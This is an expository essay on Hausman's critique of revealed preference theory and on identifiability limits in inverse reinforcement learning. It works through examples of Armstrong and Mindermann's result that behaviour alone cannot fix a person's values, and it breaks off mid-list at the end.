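# Hausman's critique of revealed preference and the impossibility of inferring human values from behaviour alone

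## Inferring what people want from what they choose, 1938 to 2000

Revealed preference theory, in economics, holds that a person's preferences are just patterns in what the person chooses or would choose, or that choices are the only admissible evidence about them. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, a program infers what a person is trying to achieve by observing what they do. Both approaches, developed between 1938 and 2000, raise the question of how much behaviour alone can show about what people want. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice shows a preference only when combined with what the chooser believes. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result about machines that learn human values by observation: any behaviour fits any goal unless the observer assumes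 something about how the person turns goals into actions.

### Samuelson's programme

Economists once largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. On that account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone prefers X to Y because X yields more "utility", meaning more pleasure. But nobody could measure pleasure, so Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should consider only which of two things a person likes better, not by how much. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for dropping measurable utility altogether, though they still took preferences to be evaluations in people's minds.

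Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought this reform had stopped halfway. The new theory relied on the rates at which a person would trade one good for another while staying equally satisfied. In a 1938 paper in *Economica*, he argued that if introspection cannot tell us how utility behaves, it cannot tell us how these rates behave either. Economists believed the usual assumption about these rates mainly because it led to plausible demand curves, which made the argument circular. He saw "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work, and proposed starting again from what consumers buy at given prices and incomes. Prices and incomes are constraints, meaning that they limit which options a person can choose. An economist can look them up, along with the purchases, without asking what the buyer felt.

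Scholars disagree about how far Samuelson wanted to take this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry presents his 1938 proposal as an attempt to define preference by choice and so remove mental states from economics. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and calls that picture misleading, because from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured a theory of ordinal utility, which ranks options without quantifying their utility. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that revealed preference is a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. So it seems safer to attribute the strict view, that preference is defined by choice, to some of its later defenders. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Hausman quotes in the chapter *Revealed-Preference Theory*, wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility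 maximization" and "choice" are synonymous.

### When choices amount to a ranking

For this programme to work, an economist must be able to derive from a record of choices a ranking that behaves like a preference, which means one that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any options x and y, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them level. It is transitive if, whenever the person ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, they also rank x at least as high as z.

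Economists infer a ranking from choices using a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. Hausman calls the theorem built on this condition the revelation theorem. Roughly, if someone picks one option from every set on offer, including all the pairs and triples, and those choices satisfy the condition, then there is a complete and transitive ranking such that the person always picks the highest-ranked option available.

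Suppose Ana takes tea when offered tea or coffee, and coffee when offered coffee or water. She also takes tea when offered tea or water, and when offered all three. These choices all fit the ranking tea, coffee, water. If she had taken coffee when offered all three, she would have broken the condition, because she had already taken tea when coffee was available, and no ranking would fit both choices.

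Suppose Ana takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. These three choices do not yet break the condition, because each pair has come up only once. But if she is then offered all three drinks, any choice she makes will break it. Taking tea conflicts with having taken water when tea was available, taking coffee conflicts with having taken tea over coffee, and taking water conflicts with having taken coffee over water. Someone who satisfies the condition on triples as well as pairs therefore cannot have a loop of this kind, so the preferences inferred from their choices are transitive. Those preferences are also complete, because the set-up requires a choice from every pair. Real shopping records cover only some of the possible sets, so for those economists use a stronger condition that directly rules out loops of any length.

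A person who likes tea and coffee equally may choose either on different days and so appear inconsistent, which is why fuller versions of the theorem use all the options a person would be willing to take. The ranking also gives only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them. Hausman's later chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares an ordinal utility function to a list on lined paper, with better options on higher lines and any numbers beside them, so long as the numbers rise with the list. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 therefore describe Ana's choices as well as 100, 7 and 0. The theorem establishes that her choices fit a ranking, and Hausman's objections begin with the question of whether that ranking is what she prefers.

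### The same task in machine learning

Ana's choices were one-off. Most of what people do comes in sequences, where a choice now affects which choices come later, and machine learning has a standard way to describe this. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out with five ingredients:

- a set of situations, written s (the technical word is "states");
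- a set of actions, written a;
- a reward function r(s,a), which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants;
- transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), the chance that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′ next;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they are.

A policy describes what the person does in every situation. A perfectly rational agent follows a policy that maximizes the expected total r(s₀,a₀) + βr(s₁,a₁) + β²r(s₂,a₂) + ….

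In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This suits chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but it suits scrambling an egg much less well, because nobody knows what reward to write down. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the observed behaviour of an agent that acts optimally. They gave three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic observer who has seen only a limited number of action sequences. They hoped to model how humans and animals learn, and to build machines that could learn a skill from a demonstrator.

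A machine that simply copied the policy would capture only what people do under present conditions, while a reward function should also predict what they would do under different ones. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish drivers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what they want, then calculated how they would respond to other rates.

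### What stays ambiguous when the agent is perfectly rational

Ng and Russell recognised from the start that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. They called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the reward functions that fit, they preferred one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which a computer can find efficiently. But this rule only breaks ties, and the observed behaviour gives no reason to think that it selects the person's actual reward function.

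A subtler ambiguity remains even among rewards that are not trivial. Take any reward function r and replace it with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s,a) − h(s).

Here h is any rule that assigns a number to each situation, and the sum runs over all the situations s′ that might come next. The new reward adds the discounted average of h over the situations the action might lead to, and subtracts h for the present situation. Over a sequence of actions, these terms cancel because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Only −h for the starting situation remains, and the person cannot change where they started. Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the same plan remains best.

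Suppose Ben is either at home or in the park, and can stay or walk to the other place. Let β be 0.5, and let h be 0 for home and 4 for the park.

| Situation and action | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Home, walk to park | −1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Park, stay | 2 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Park, walk home | −1 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −5 |

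Under the original reward, Ben dislikes walking and enjoys the park. Staying at the park forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so setting out from home is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Never leaving home is worth 0, so he walks to the park and stays. Under the new reward, he enjoys the walk out, gets nothing from the park and detests the walk back. Setting out is still worth 1 and never leaving is still worth 0, so he does the same thing. Watching Ben in these conditions, for any length of time, could not show which reward he has.

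The two explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose the park gate is locked, so that a walk to the park ends with Ben back at home. He will stay in if he dislikes walking and wants the park, but set out every time if he likes the walk. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions which agree perfectly on behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wanted the reward function in order to predict behaviour in new environments.

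### One model in two fields

Real people do not choose the same thing every time, and both fields had to allow for this. Economists who study sequences of choices, in a field called dynamic discrete choice that Rust helped to found in the 1980s, assume that people always take the best option but respond to passing influences that the observer cannot see. Later work in IRL instead gives the agent a small bonus for being unpredictable. With the usual technical choices, both lead to the same formula for the probability of an action:

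π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, σ sets the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. With two options whose values differ by 1, a person with σ = 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with σ = 0.25 takes it about 98% of the time. The assumption that people choose better options more often, but with random errors, is called noisy rationality. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that once the noise in the two models is on the same scale, the same reward function produces the same behaviour in both, so observed choices cannot show which explanation of the noise is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread of the assumption from economists' revealed preferences to recommender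 systems and the training of AI systems on human feedback.

Noise reduces the ambiguity. A noisy chooser with a reward of zero everywhere would pick at random, so a zero reward no longer fits all behaviour. The only freedom left is the choice of h. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show this by counting. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k unknown numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of h per situation. Ben's case has four unknowns, and his behaviour leaves two of them free.

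Economists usually fill the gap by assuming in advance what the reward of one action is in each situation. Kang calls this a normalisation that leaves the model free to represent any preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Ben's case suggests that Kang is right about fitting observed behaviour, and Rawat and Rust about predicting new behaviour. An economist who assumes that staying put is worth zero in both places will fit Ben's behaviour perfectly and arrive at the right-hand column of the table. But if Ben loves the park, the economist will wrongly predict that he will keep walking there when the gate is locked.

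The alternative is to gather more evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two suitable discount factors, determines that function up to a constant. Watching Ben on a day when the gate is locked would tell the two accounts apart, provided he knows it is locked.

### What the observer takes for granted

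That proviso concerns belief. The probabilities p(s′|s,a) in the formulas should be the ones the person has in mind, but an observer can normally measure only how often things actually happen. The standard solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and point out that even methods that never estimate the probabilities make it implicitly. Sometimes a researcher can instead infer beliefs from choices by taking the reward as given. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players simply want to win the game they are serving, and used their serves to work out what they believed about their chances. Hausman's case against revealed preference rests on this dependence of choice on belief.

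The other assumption is that people are rational. Noisy rationality allows for random errors but not systematic ones, such as the framing effects and misjudged probabilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list from decades of psychological research. Rawat and Rust doubt this assumption too. They observe that humans evidently are not perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, and that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. Every method described so far assumes at least that people are trying, with some success, to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what can be inferred without that assumption.

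## Hausman's case against revealed preference, 2000 to 2012, and the replies

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it. He thought its defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable but wrongly concluded that economists should never mention subjective states. His 2012 book made the case at length. He has few objections to economists' actual work, but he criticises Gul and Pesendorfer, who defend the strict view, for misdescribing it.

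In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates the theory's claim about what preferences are from its claim about what counts as evidence of them. The first claim supports the second, because if preferences are choices, nobody needs other evidence of them. But someone could accept that choices are the best evidence economists have while holding that preferences are something else. Hausman mostly attacks the first claim, and he never denies that choices are evidence. An economist can also use the mathematical tools that grew out of Samuelson's work without accepting either claim.

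### What Hausman means by preference

Hausman arrives at his definition by asking what preferences must be like for economists' axioms to hold of them even roughly. Besides completeness and transitivity, Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, identifies three assumptions that economists rely on but seldom write down. Preferences do not change from one context to another, they stay largely stable over the period under study, and they determine choices. He calls the last of these choice determination, and it has two parts:

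- if a person knows which options are available and chooses x, there is no available option that the person prefers to x;
- if a person knows of an available option x that they prefer to all the others, they choose x.

Both parts depend on what the person knows. People choose the option they rank highest among those they think are available, so someone unaware of a better option may choose a worse one.

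If choice determination holds, so that preferences, beliefs and constraints together settle what Jill does, then her preferences must cover everything else that matters to her. A ranking of her options only by her own enjoyment, or only by how much each would benefit her uncle, would not predict what she does unless that was all she cared about. Hausman therefore defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is total because it covers every consideration the person finds relevant, subjective because it ranks the options as that person understands them, and comparative because it ranks them against one another. It need not be selfish, since someone can want a party to win the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect them. It also need not be wise, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

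Erik Angner objected in 2018 that this commits economists to an implausible psychology, in which people weigh every consideration before they prefer anything. Hausman admits that some of his wording suggests this, but says he meant nearly the opposite. He argues that people cannot form complete and transitive rankings of everything, and that economists who attribute such rankings to them are idealising, which works tolerably well for someone choosing from a short list of cars. Angner also pointed out that leading post-war economists refused to connect preferences with anything subjective. Hausman agrees that some of them did, including Samuelson, but thinks they misunderstood what their own practice required.

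### Preference as actual choice

Chapter 3 of the book considers preference first as actual choice, then as hypothetical choice, and then as choice given belief. An example from Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) shows the main problem with the first view. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, but only Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed tonight. The table shows where a diner would go under each combination of preference and belief.

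| The diner believes | Prefers Vesuvio | Prefers Bella Napoli |
|---|---|---|
| Both are open | Vesuvio | Bella Napoli |
| Only Bella Napoli is open | Bella Napoli | Bella Napoli |
| Only Vesuvio is open | Vesuvio | Vesuvio |

Dinner at Bella Napoli fits three of the six combinations, and both preferences appear among them. Once an observer learns that Vincent thinks both places are open, Vincent's choice shows which he prefers. Learning that Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed only stops the observer from drawing the wrong conclusion, because Tony's choice is then no evidence of how he ranks the two. Watching Tony for longer does not by itself show which restaurant he prefers. If he goes to Vesuvio next week, he may have found out that it is open, or he may have changed his mind about the pizza.

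People can also be wrong about what an option is. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An economist who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly.

The economist cannot first establish the beliefs from behaviour alone, because inferring them requires knowing what the person wants. Someone who carries an umbrella probably expects rain, but only if they want to stay dry. Guala describes the behaviourist as trapped in a circle. Hausman points out that asking people does not avoid the circle, because when Amy says she believes something, her listener has to assume that she aims to tell the truth, which is an assumption about her preferences. Likewise, Anderson and colleagues could infer tennis players' beliefs from their serves only because they assumed the players wanted to win.

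The argument has less force where revealed preference theory began. Guala notes that Samuelson's approach concerned choices without risk, by consumers with perfect information about what they were buying. If consumers are that well informed, false beliefs cannot mislead the economist. But an economist who assumes perfect information has already assumed something about what consumers believe.

Games raise a separate difficulty, because players care about outcomes they never get to choose between. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to lend Leo her car. If she keeps it, nothing more happens. If she lends it, Leo decides whether to fill the tank before he returns it. Maya prefers getting the car back with a full tank to keeping it at home, and prefers keeping it at home to getting it back empty. She thinks Leo would rather not pay for petrol, so she keeps the car.

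Defining this game requires stating how Maya ranks a full tank against an empty one, but she never chooses between them, because that choice would be Leo's. Her decision also depends on what she thinks Leo prefers, and he never reveals his preference, because she never gives him the car. If preferences were only patterns in actual choices, neither of them would have the preferences that the game requires.

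Beck makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The players' rankings of the outcomes explain why both defect, but neither player can pick an outcome alone. Both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, which makes the game a dilemma, and neither player is ever offered a choice between those two outcomes.

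Hausman's third complaint is that equating preference with choice makes explanation trivial. If preferring x just is choosing x, then "he chose x because he preferred it" repeats the choice it was supposed to explain. Economists avoid this by deriving preferences among actions from preferences among their consequences, together with beliefs about how likely those consequences are. Voters, for instance, care who wins, though no single voter decides that. Someone's past vote helps predict their vote between two new candidates only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities they like.

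Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this complaint, along with the related one that a choice cannot cause itself, relies on a view of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject. Vredenburgh recommends a unificationist account, on which, roughly, someone explains a fact by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many others. This seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality, since a ranking that fits hundreds of purchases is informative about each of them. Hausman allows that consumer theory avoids triviality, because it explains purchases by prices and incomes as well as preferences. Beck observes that Hausman's definition of preference has much the same problem with single choices, since a person with true beliefs acts on their total evaluation almost by definition.

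The idea that one choice causes another is harder to defend. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, and also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Beck argues that if someone changed only the first choice, say by moving her hand to the tea, whatever made her favour coffee would still be there, and she would still want the coin toss for coffee. Her two choices go together because they have a common cause, which Beck thinks is a better candidate for her preference than either choice.

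### Preference as hypothetical choice

A defender of revealed preference can say that Maya would choose the full tank if someone offered her both. Thoma's definition allows this. She writes that to ascribe a preference for a over b is to say only that the person "does or would choose a over b" from some specified set of options.

Hausman first shows why actual choices are not enough to define preference. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it when only those two were on offer, he does not prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when both were on offer, he does prefer toast, but by the same test he also prefers bran flakes. Yet we can infer nothing about his preferences from his never having faced the choice.

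So the definition has to rely on what he would choose, but as Hausman writes, "Hypothetical choice is not choice." A claim about what he would choose is a prediction, and to make it, the theorist must assume that he is now disposed to take the toast if he came to believe that he faced that choice. Hausman holds that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already a preference in the mental sense.

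Guala agrees that a preference is a disposition but disputes that it is mental. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing the chemistry, and we can know that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza without knowing what goes on in his head. Having once been ill after eating it, he might refuse it the first time from a gut feeling, the second after some thought, and the third from habit. Guala says that he has the same preference throughout. The chooser doesn't have to be a person either. Laboratory mice will work for different kinds of water in a way that fits a demand curve, and hermit crabs given electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one.

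Guala's best case is a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. If they vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. A car buyer who always picks whichever of two cars is better on more of three criteria, comfort, speed and price, can choose in the same kind of cycle. The buyer's cycle is caused by a mental shortcut, but the committee's is caused by the voting rule, and psychology would not correct it.

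Hausman found this compelling. He now agrees that committees, animals or robots can have belief-dependent dispositions, and says that his mental account covers only human preferences. That makes it less general than an account that equates preference with choice. But the concession gives little support to revealed preference theory, because Guala's dispositions still depend on beliefs, so Tony's dinner is as poor a guide to his preferences on Guala's account as on Hausman's.

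### Preference as choice given belief

Thoma's main defence accepts that beliefs matter and includes them in the description of the options. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), she argues that the objections show only that revealed preference theorists need a "limited mentalism" about what a person is choosing between, and that preferences can still be patterns in choice. Beck quotes her two conditions for describing the options. The description must be consistent with what the person believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include a feature whenever the person would choose differently if they believed it was absent. On this approach, Tony never passed over Vesuvio, because it was not among his options as he saw them.

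Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent are then no longer making the same choice. Vincent could have gone to Vesuvio instead of Bella Napoli, but Tony could not. An observer would see both men go in to eat, but could not tell from their behaviour what options either was choosing between. To find out, the economist has to know their beliefs, and therefore something about their preferences in the ordinary mental sense. Hausman grants that Thoma could say economists don't need a theory of how to attribute beliefs.

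Beck asks why, under the second condition, a feature should count only when it would change the choice. The obvious explanation is that these are the features the person cares about, but then the theorist has used information about motives without calling it that. Thoma could answer that her condition concerns only how choices vary with beliefs, not why. If so, she can perhaps keep the claim that preferences are patterns in choice. But she has given up the claim that choices are the only evidence needed, since the same choices support different preferences depending on what people believe.

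She also argues, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, that economists' preferences cannot be mental attitudes. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To find a consistent ranking, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a relaxed day from coffee before a meeting, but people seldom form attitudes about options described so finely. Hausman agrees, but points out that the record of the woman's choices is no finer. A theorist who has seen her choose coffee once and tea once will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a calm day because of a sore throat. Treating preferences as independent of context is an idealisation on either view.

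Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real states, comparable to the electrons that physicists posit to explain what they observe. This view also makes more kinds of evidence relevant. In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. Beck argues that Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if he expected others to. This makes sense if the same preference can underlie both his choices and his regret. Someone who thinks preferences are only choices could use the same evidence, but would have trouble explaining why it is relevant.

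### Whether consistent preferences lie beneath people's errors

Poor judgement, like false beliefs, can make choices misrepresent what people want. In the 2012 book Hausman denies that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making them better off, but he thinks self-interested, well-informed and undistorted preferences are good evidence of what benefits people. Where preferences don't meet these conditions, he advises economists to "purify" them of mistakes, such as those caused by inattention, overconfidence or a bias towards the status quo.

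Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have a consistent underlying preference to recover. They cite an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave others the mug before asking what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although both groups could leave with either the mug or money. Calling the difference irrational does not show which figure is too high or too low.

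They then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. If sound reasoning shows that one option is better, SuperReasoner will take it, but Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options. Where it cannot, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever he feels drawn to, which may be the more prominent one. An economist who treats Joe's inconsistency as an error therefore assumes that Joe has an inner rational agent with complete preferences.

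Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms and distances his view of welfare from that of the behavioural economists who are their main target. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, accept that he does not fully endorse the approach, and answer two of his suggestions. One is to run experiments that present the options without bias. They reply that nobody knows which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither method is obviously at fault.

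Hausman also suggests that we can learn what matters to Joe without supposing an inner rational agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues reply that his regrets may depend on context too. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake.

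Hausman seems right that a lasting pattern of regret is better evidence of what Joe prefers than a single choice at lunch. If Joe regrets the cake for weeks and hardly ever regrets the fruit, most people would conclude that he would rather eat fruit. Hausman later insisted that complete rankings are an idealisation, which also fits the possibility that Joe sometimes has no settled preference. But if Joe's regrets change with his surroundings, more observations of the same kind will not show which regrets are mistaken. To decide that, an economist needs a view about which conditions are good for judging, and that view must come from something other than Joe's behaviour.

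## Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, 2015 to 2019

A program that infers preferences also needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes, and a programmer has to supply them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did so in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), which first circulated in 2015 and cites Hausman's book. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats every mistake as random noise may predict the smoking very well and still infer the wrong values for this person.

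"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2015) describes a program that infers preferences and false beliefs together with one systematic bias, hyperbolic discounting. A person with this bias divides the value of a reward d days away by something like 1 + d. They take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is only 55. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee these changes of mind, and a "sophisticated" one does.

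Suppose an agent thinks a vegetarian café is better overall than a donut shop. A naive agent sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes the donut shop, and stops there instead, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The program calculates how likely different combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting are to produce the observed walks. In one test the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, having taken the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version that did not model susceptibility to temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

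Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% (±7) thought the agent preferred the café. The researchers report this as a majority agreeing with the program, but the interval includes 50%. If each person gave a single yes-or-no answer, the usual margin would be about twice as wide. Their other experiments are better evidence that people allow for bias. When 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it favour the café before, the explanations they rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People without that background more often mentioned preferences or false beliefs, such as the agent not knowing about a closer donut shop.

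The authors chose the list of possible biases in advance. An agent could discount naively, in a sophisticated way, or not at all, and its only other sources of error were noise and false beliefs. They also defined an agent's real preference as its ranking before discounting, which makes going into the donut shop a lapse. The program could not have learned that definition from the walks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such list.

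### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a policy π, a reward function R with scores between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's skills, biases and errors, turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must then infer p and R from π.

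Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call "trivial", uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Ruling out the planner that ignores the reward function would not help, even though few people believe that anyone's actions are wholly unconnected with what they want. Any planner that seems realistic can be altered to give π for R while responding to every other reward function as before, and the altered planner fits too. New environments cannot settle the matter either. A locked park gate could do so when the agent was perfectly rational, but here π already includes what the person does when the gate is locked.

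Suppose Priya works on the fifth floor and takes the lift up and the stairs down. A natural explanation is that she wants the exercise in both directions but is too lazy to climb. In this explanation, R gives 1 to the stairs and 0 to the lift, and p picks the action with the higher reward, except that it always picks the lift going up. The table compares this reward function with three others that Armstrong and Mindermann's method produces.

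| Situation and action | Does Priya do it? | Exercise reward | Zero reward | Reward for whatever she does | The same, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going up, stairs | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Going up, lift | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Going down, stairs | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Going down, lift | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns belongs to what they call a degenerate pair:

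- The zero reward goes with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs "lift up, stairs down". On this account Priya wants nothing.
- The reward for whatever she does goes with a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she always does exactly what she wants.
- The negated reward goes with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account she always does what she least wants.

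All three predict Priya's behaviour perfectly, but a machine trying to help her should act differently under each. With the exercise reward, it should encourage her to take the stairs both ways. With the reward for whatever she does, it should leave her alone, and with that reward negated, it should get her to climb up and ride down.

Such a machine could have high "regret", which in machine learning means the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied machines that receive a reading of their reward that may be false. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

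The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the machine's policy earns V. The machine's regret is then M − V. If the true reward function is −R, every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the machine earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

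Suppose Priya is known only to have either the exercise reward or its mirror image, and the machine chooses for her on one trip up and one trip down. Always sending her by lift loses 2 if she wants exercise and 0 if she doesn't. Sending her up by the stairs and down by the lift loses 1 either way. No choice has a worst-case loss below 1, but this bound gives no reason to expect the worst case. If there were good grounds for thinking that the natural explanation of Priya's behaviour fits most people, the machine could do much better on average.

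NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews of it. One reviewer thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' version, since an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward. The reviewer advised putting less emphasis on the theorem and more on simplicity.

The reasoning also applies to other kinds of data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for records of people's choices between two options, when those choices may also depend on their level of attention and a default leaning towards one option. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1 in favour of A. The person may value A more by 5 and lean towards B by 4, or value B more by 5 and lean towards A by 6. More records of the same kind cannot distinguish between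 these explanations.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any way, but most people expect 10. Armstrong, who posted an early version of the argument on a web forum in October 2017, wrote that he had at first thought simplicity might help with preferences too.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain more or less all of them.

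Their argument has two steps. First, no pair that fits a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Second, adding a few lines turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a reward function that gives 1 to an action that matches the policy and 0 to any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and the difference does not grow with the complexity of the person.

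Simplicity also fails to distinguish what people want from the opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In Priya's case, −R gives −1 to the stairs and 0 to the lift. Under −p and −R, she wants to ride both ways but walks down because she is bad at getting what she wants. A program for this pair needs only two more minus signs than a program for the natural pair.

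### How far the simplicity result reaches

These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language to express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a function or finding the action with the highest score. Ordinary programming languages can do this. A language in which the sensible pair was very short would have an account of human motives built into it, so an observer who used it would be assuming the answer.

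The size of the difference in simplicity matters more. The usual way to weight theories by simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program, so a theory that needs 20 more bits is about a million times less likely. Being "about as simple" is therefore not enough to make two explanations equally probable. The NIPS reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity had a related complaint and asked for upper limits on the draft's constants. The final version only requires a constant that "we feel is intuitively low enough". With two minus signs the difference should be tiny, but which version is shorter could depend on the programming language, which seems a poor basis for deciding what Priya wants.

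Nor does the proof show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three qualitative arguments for it:

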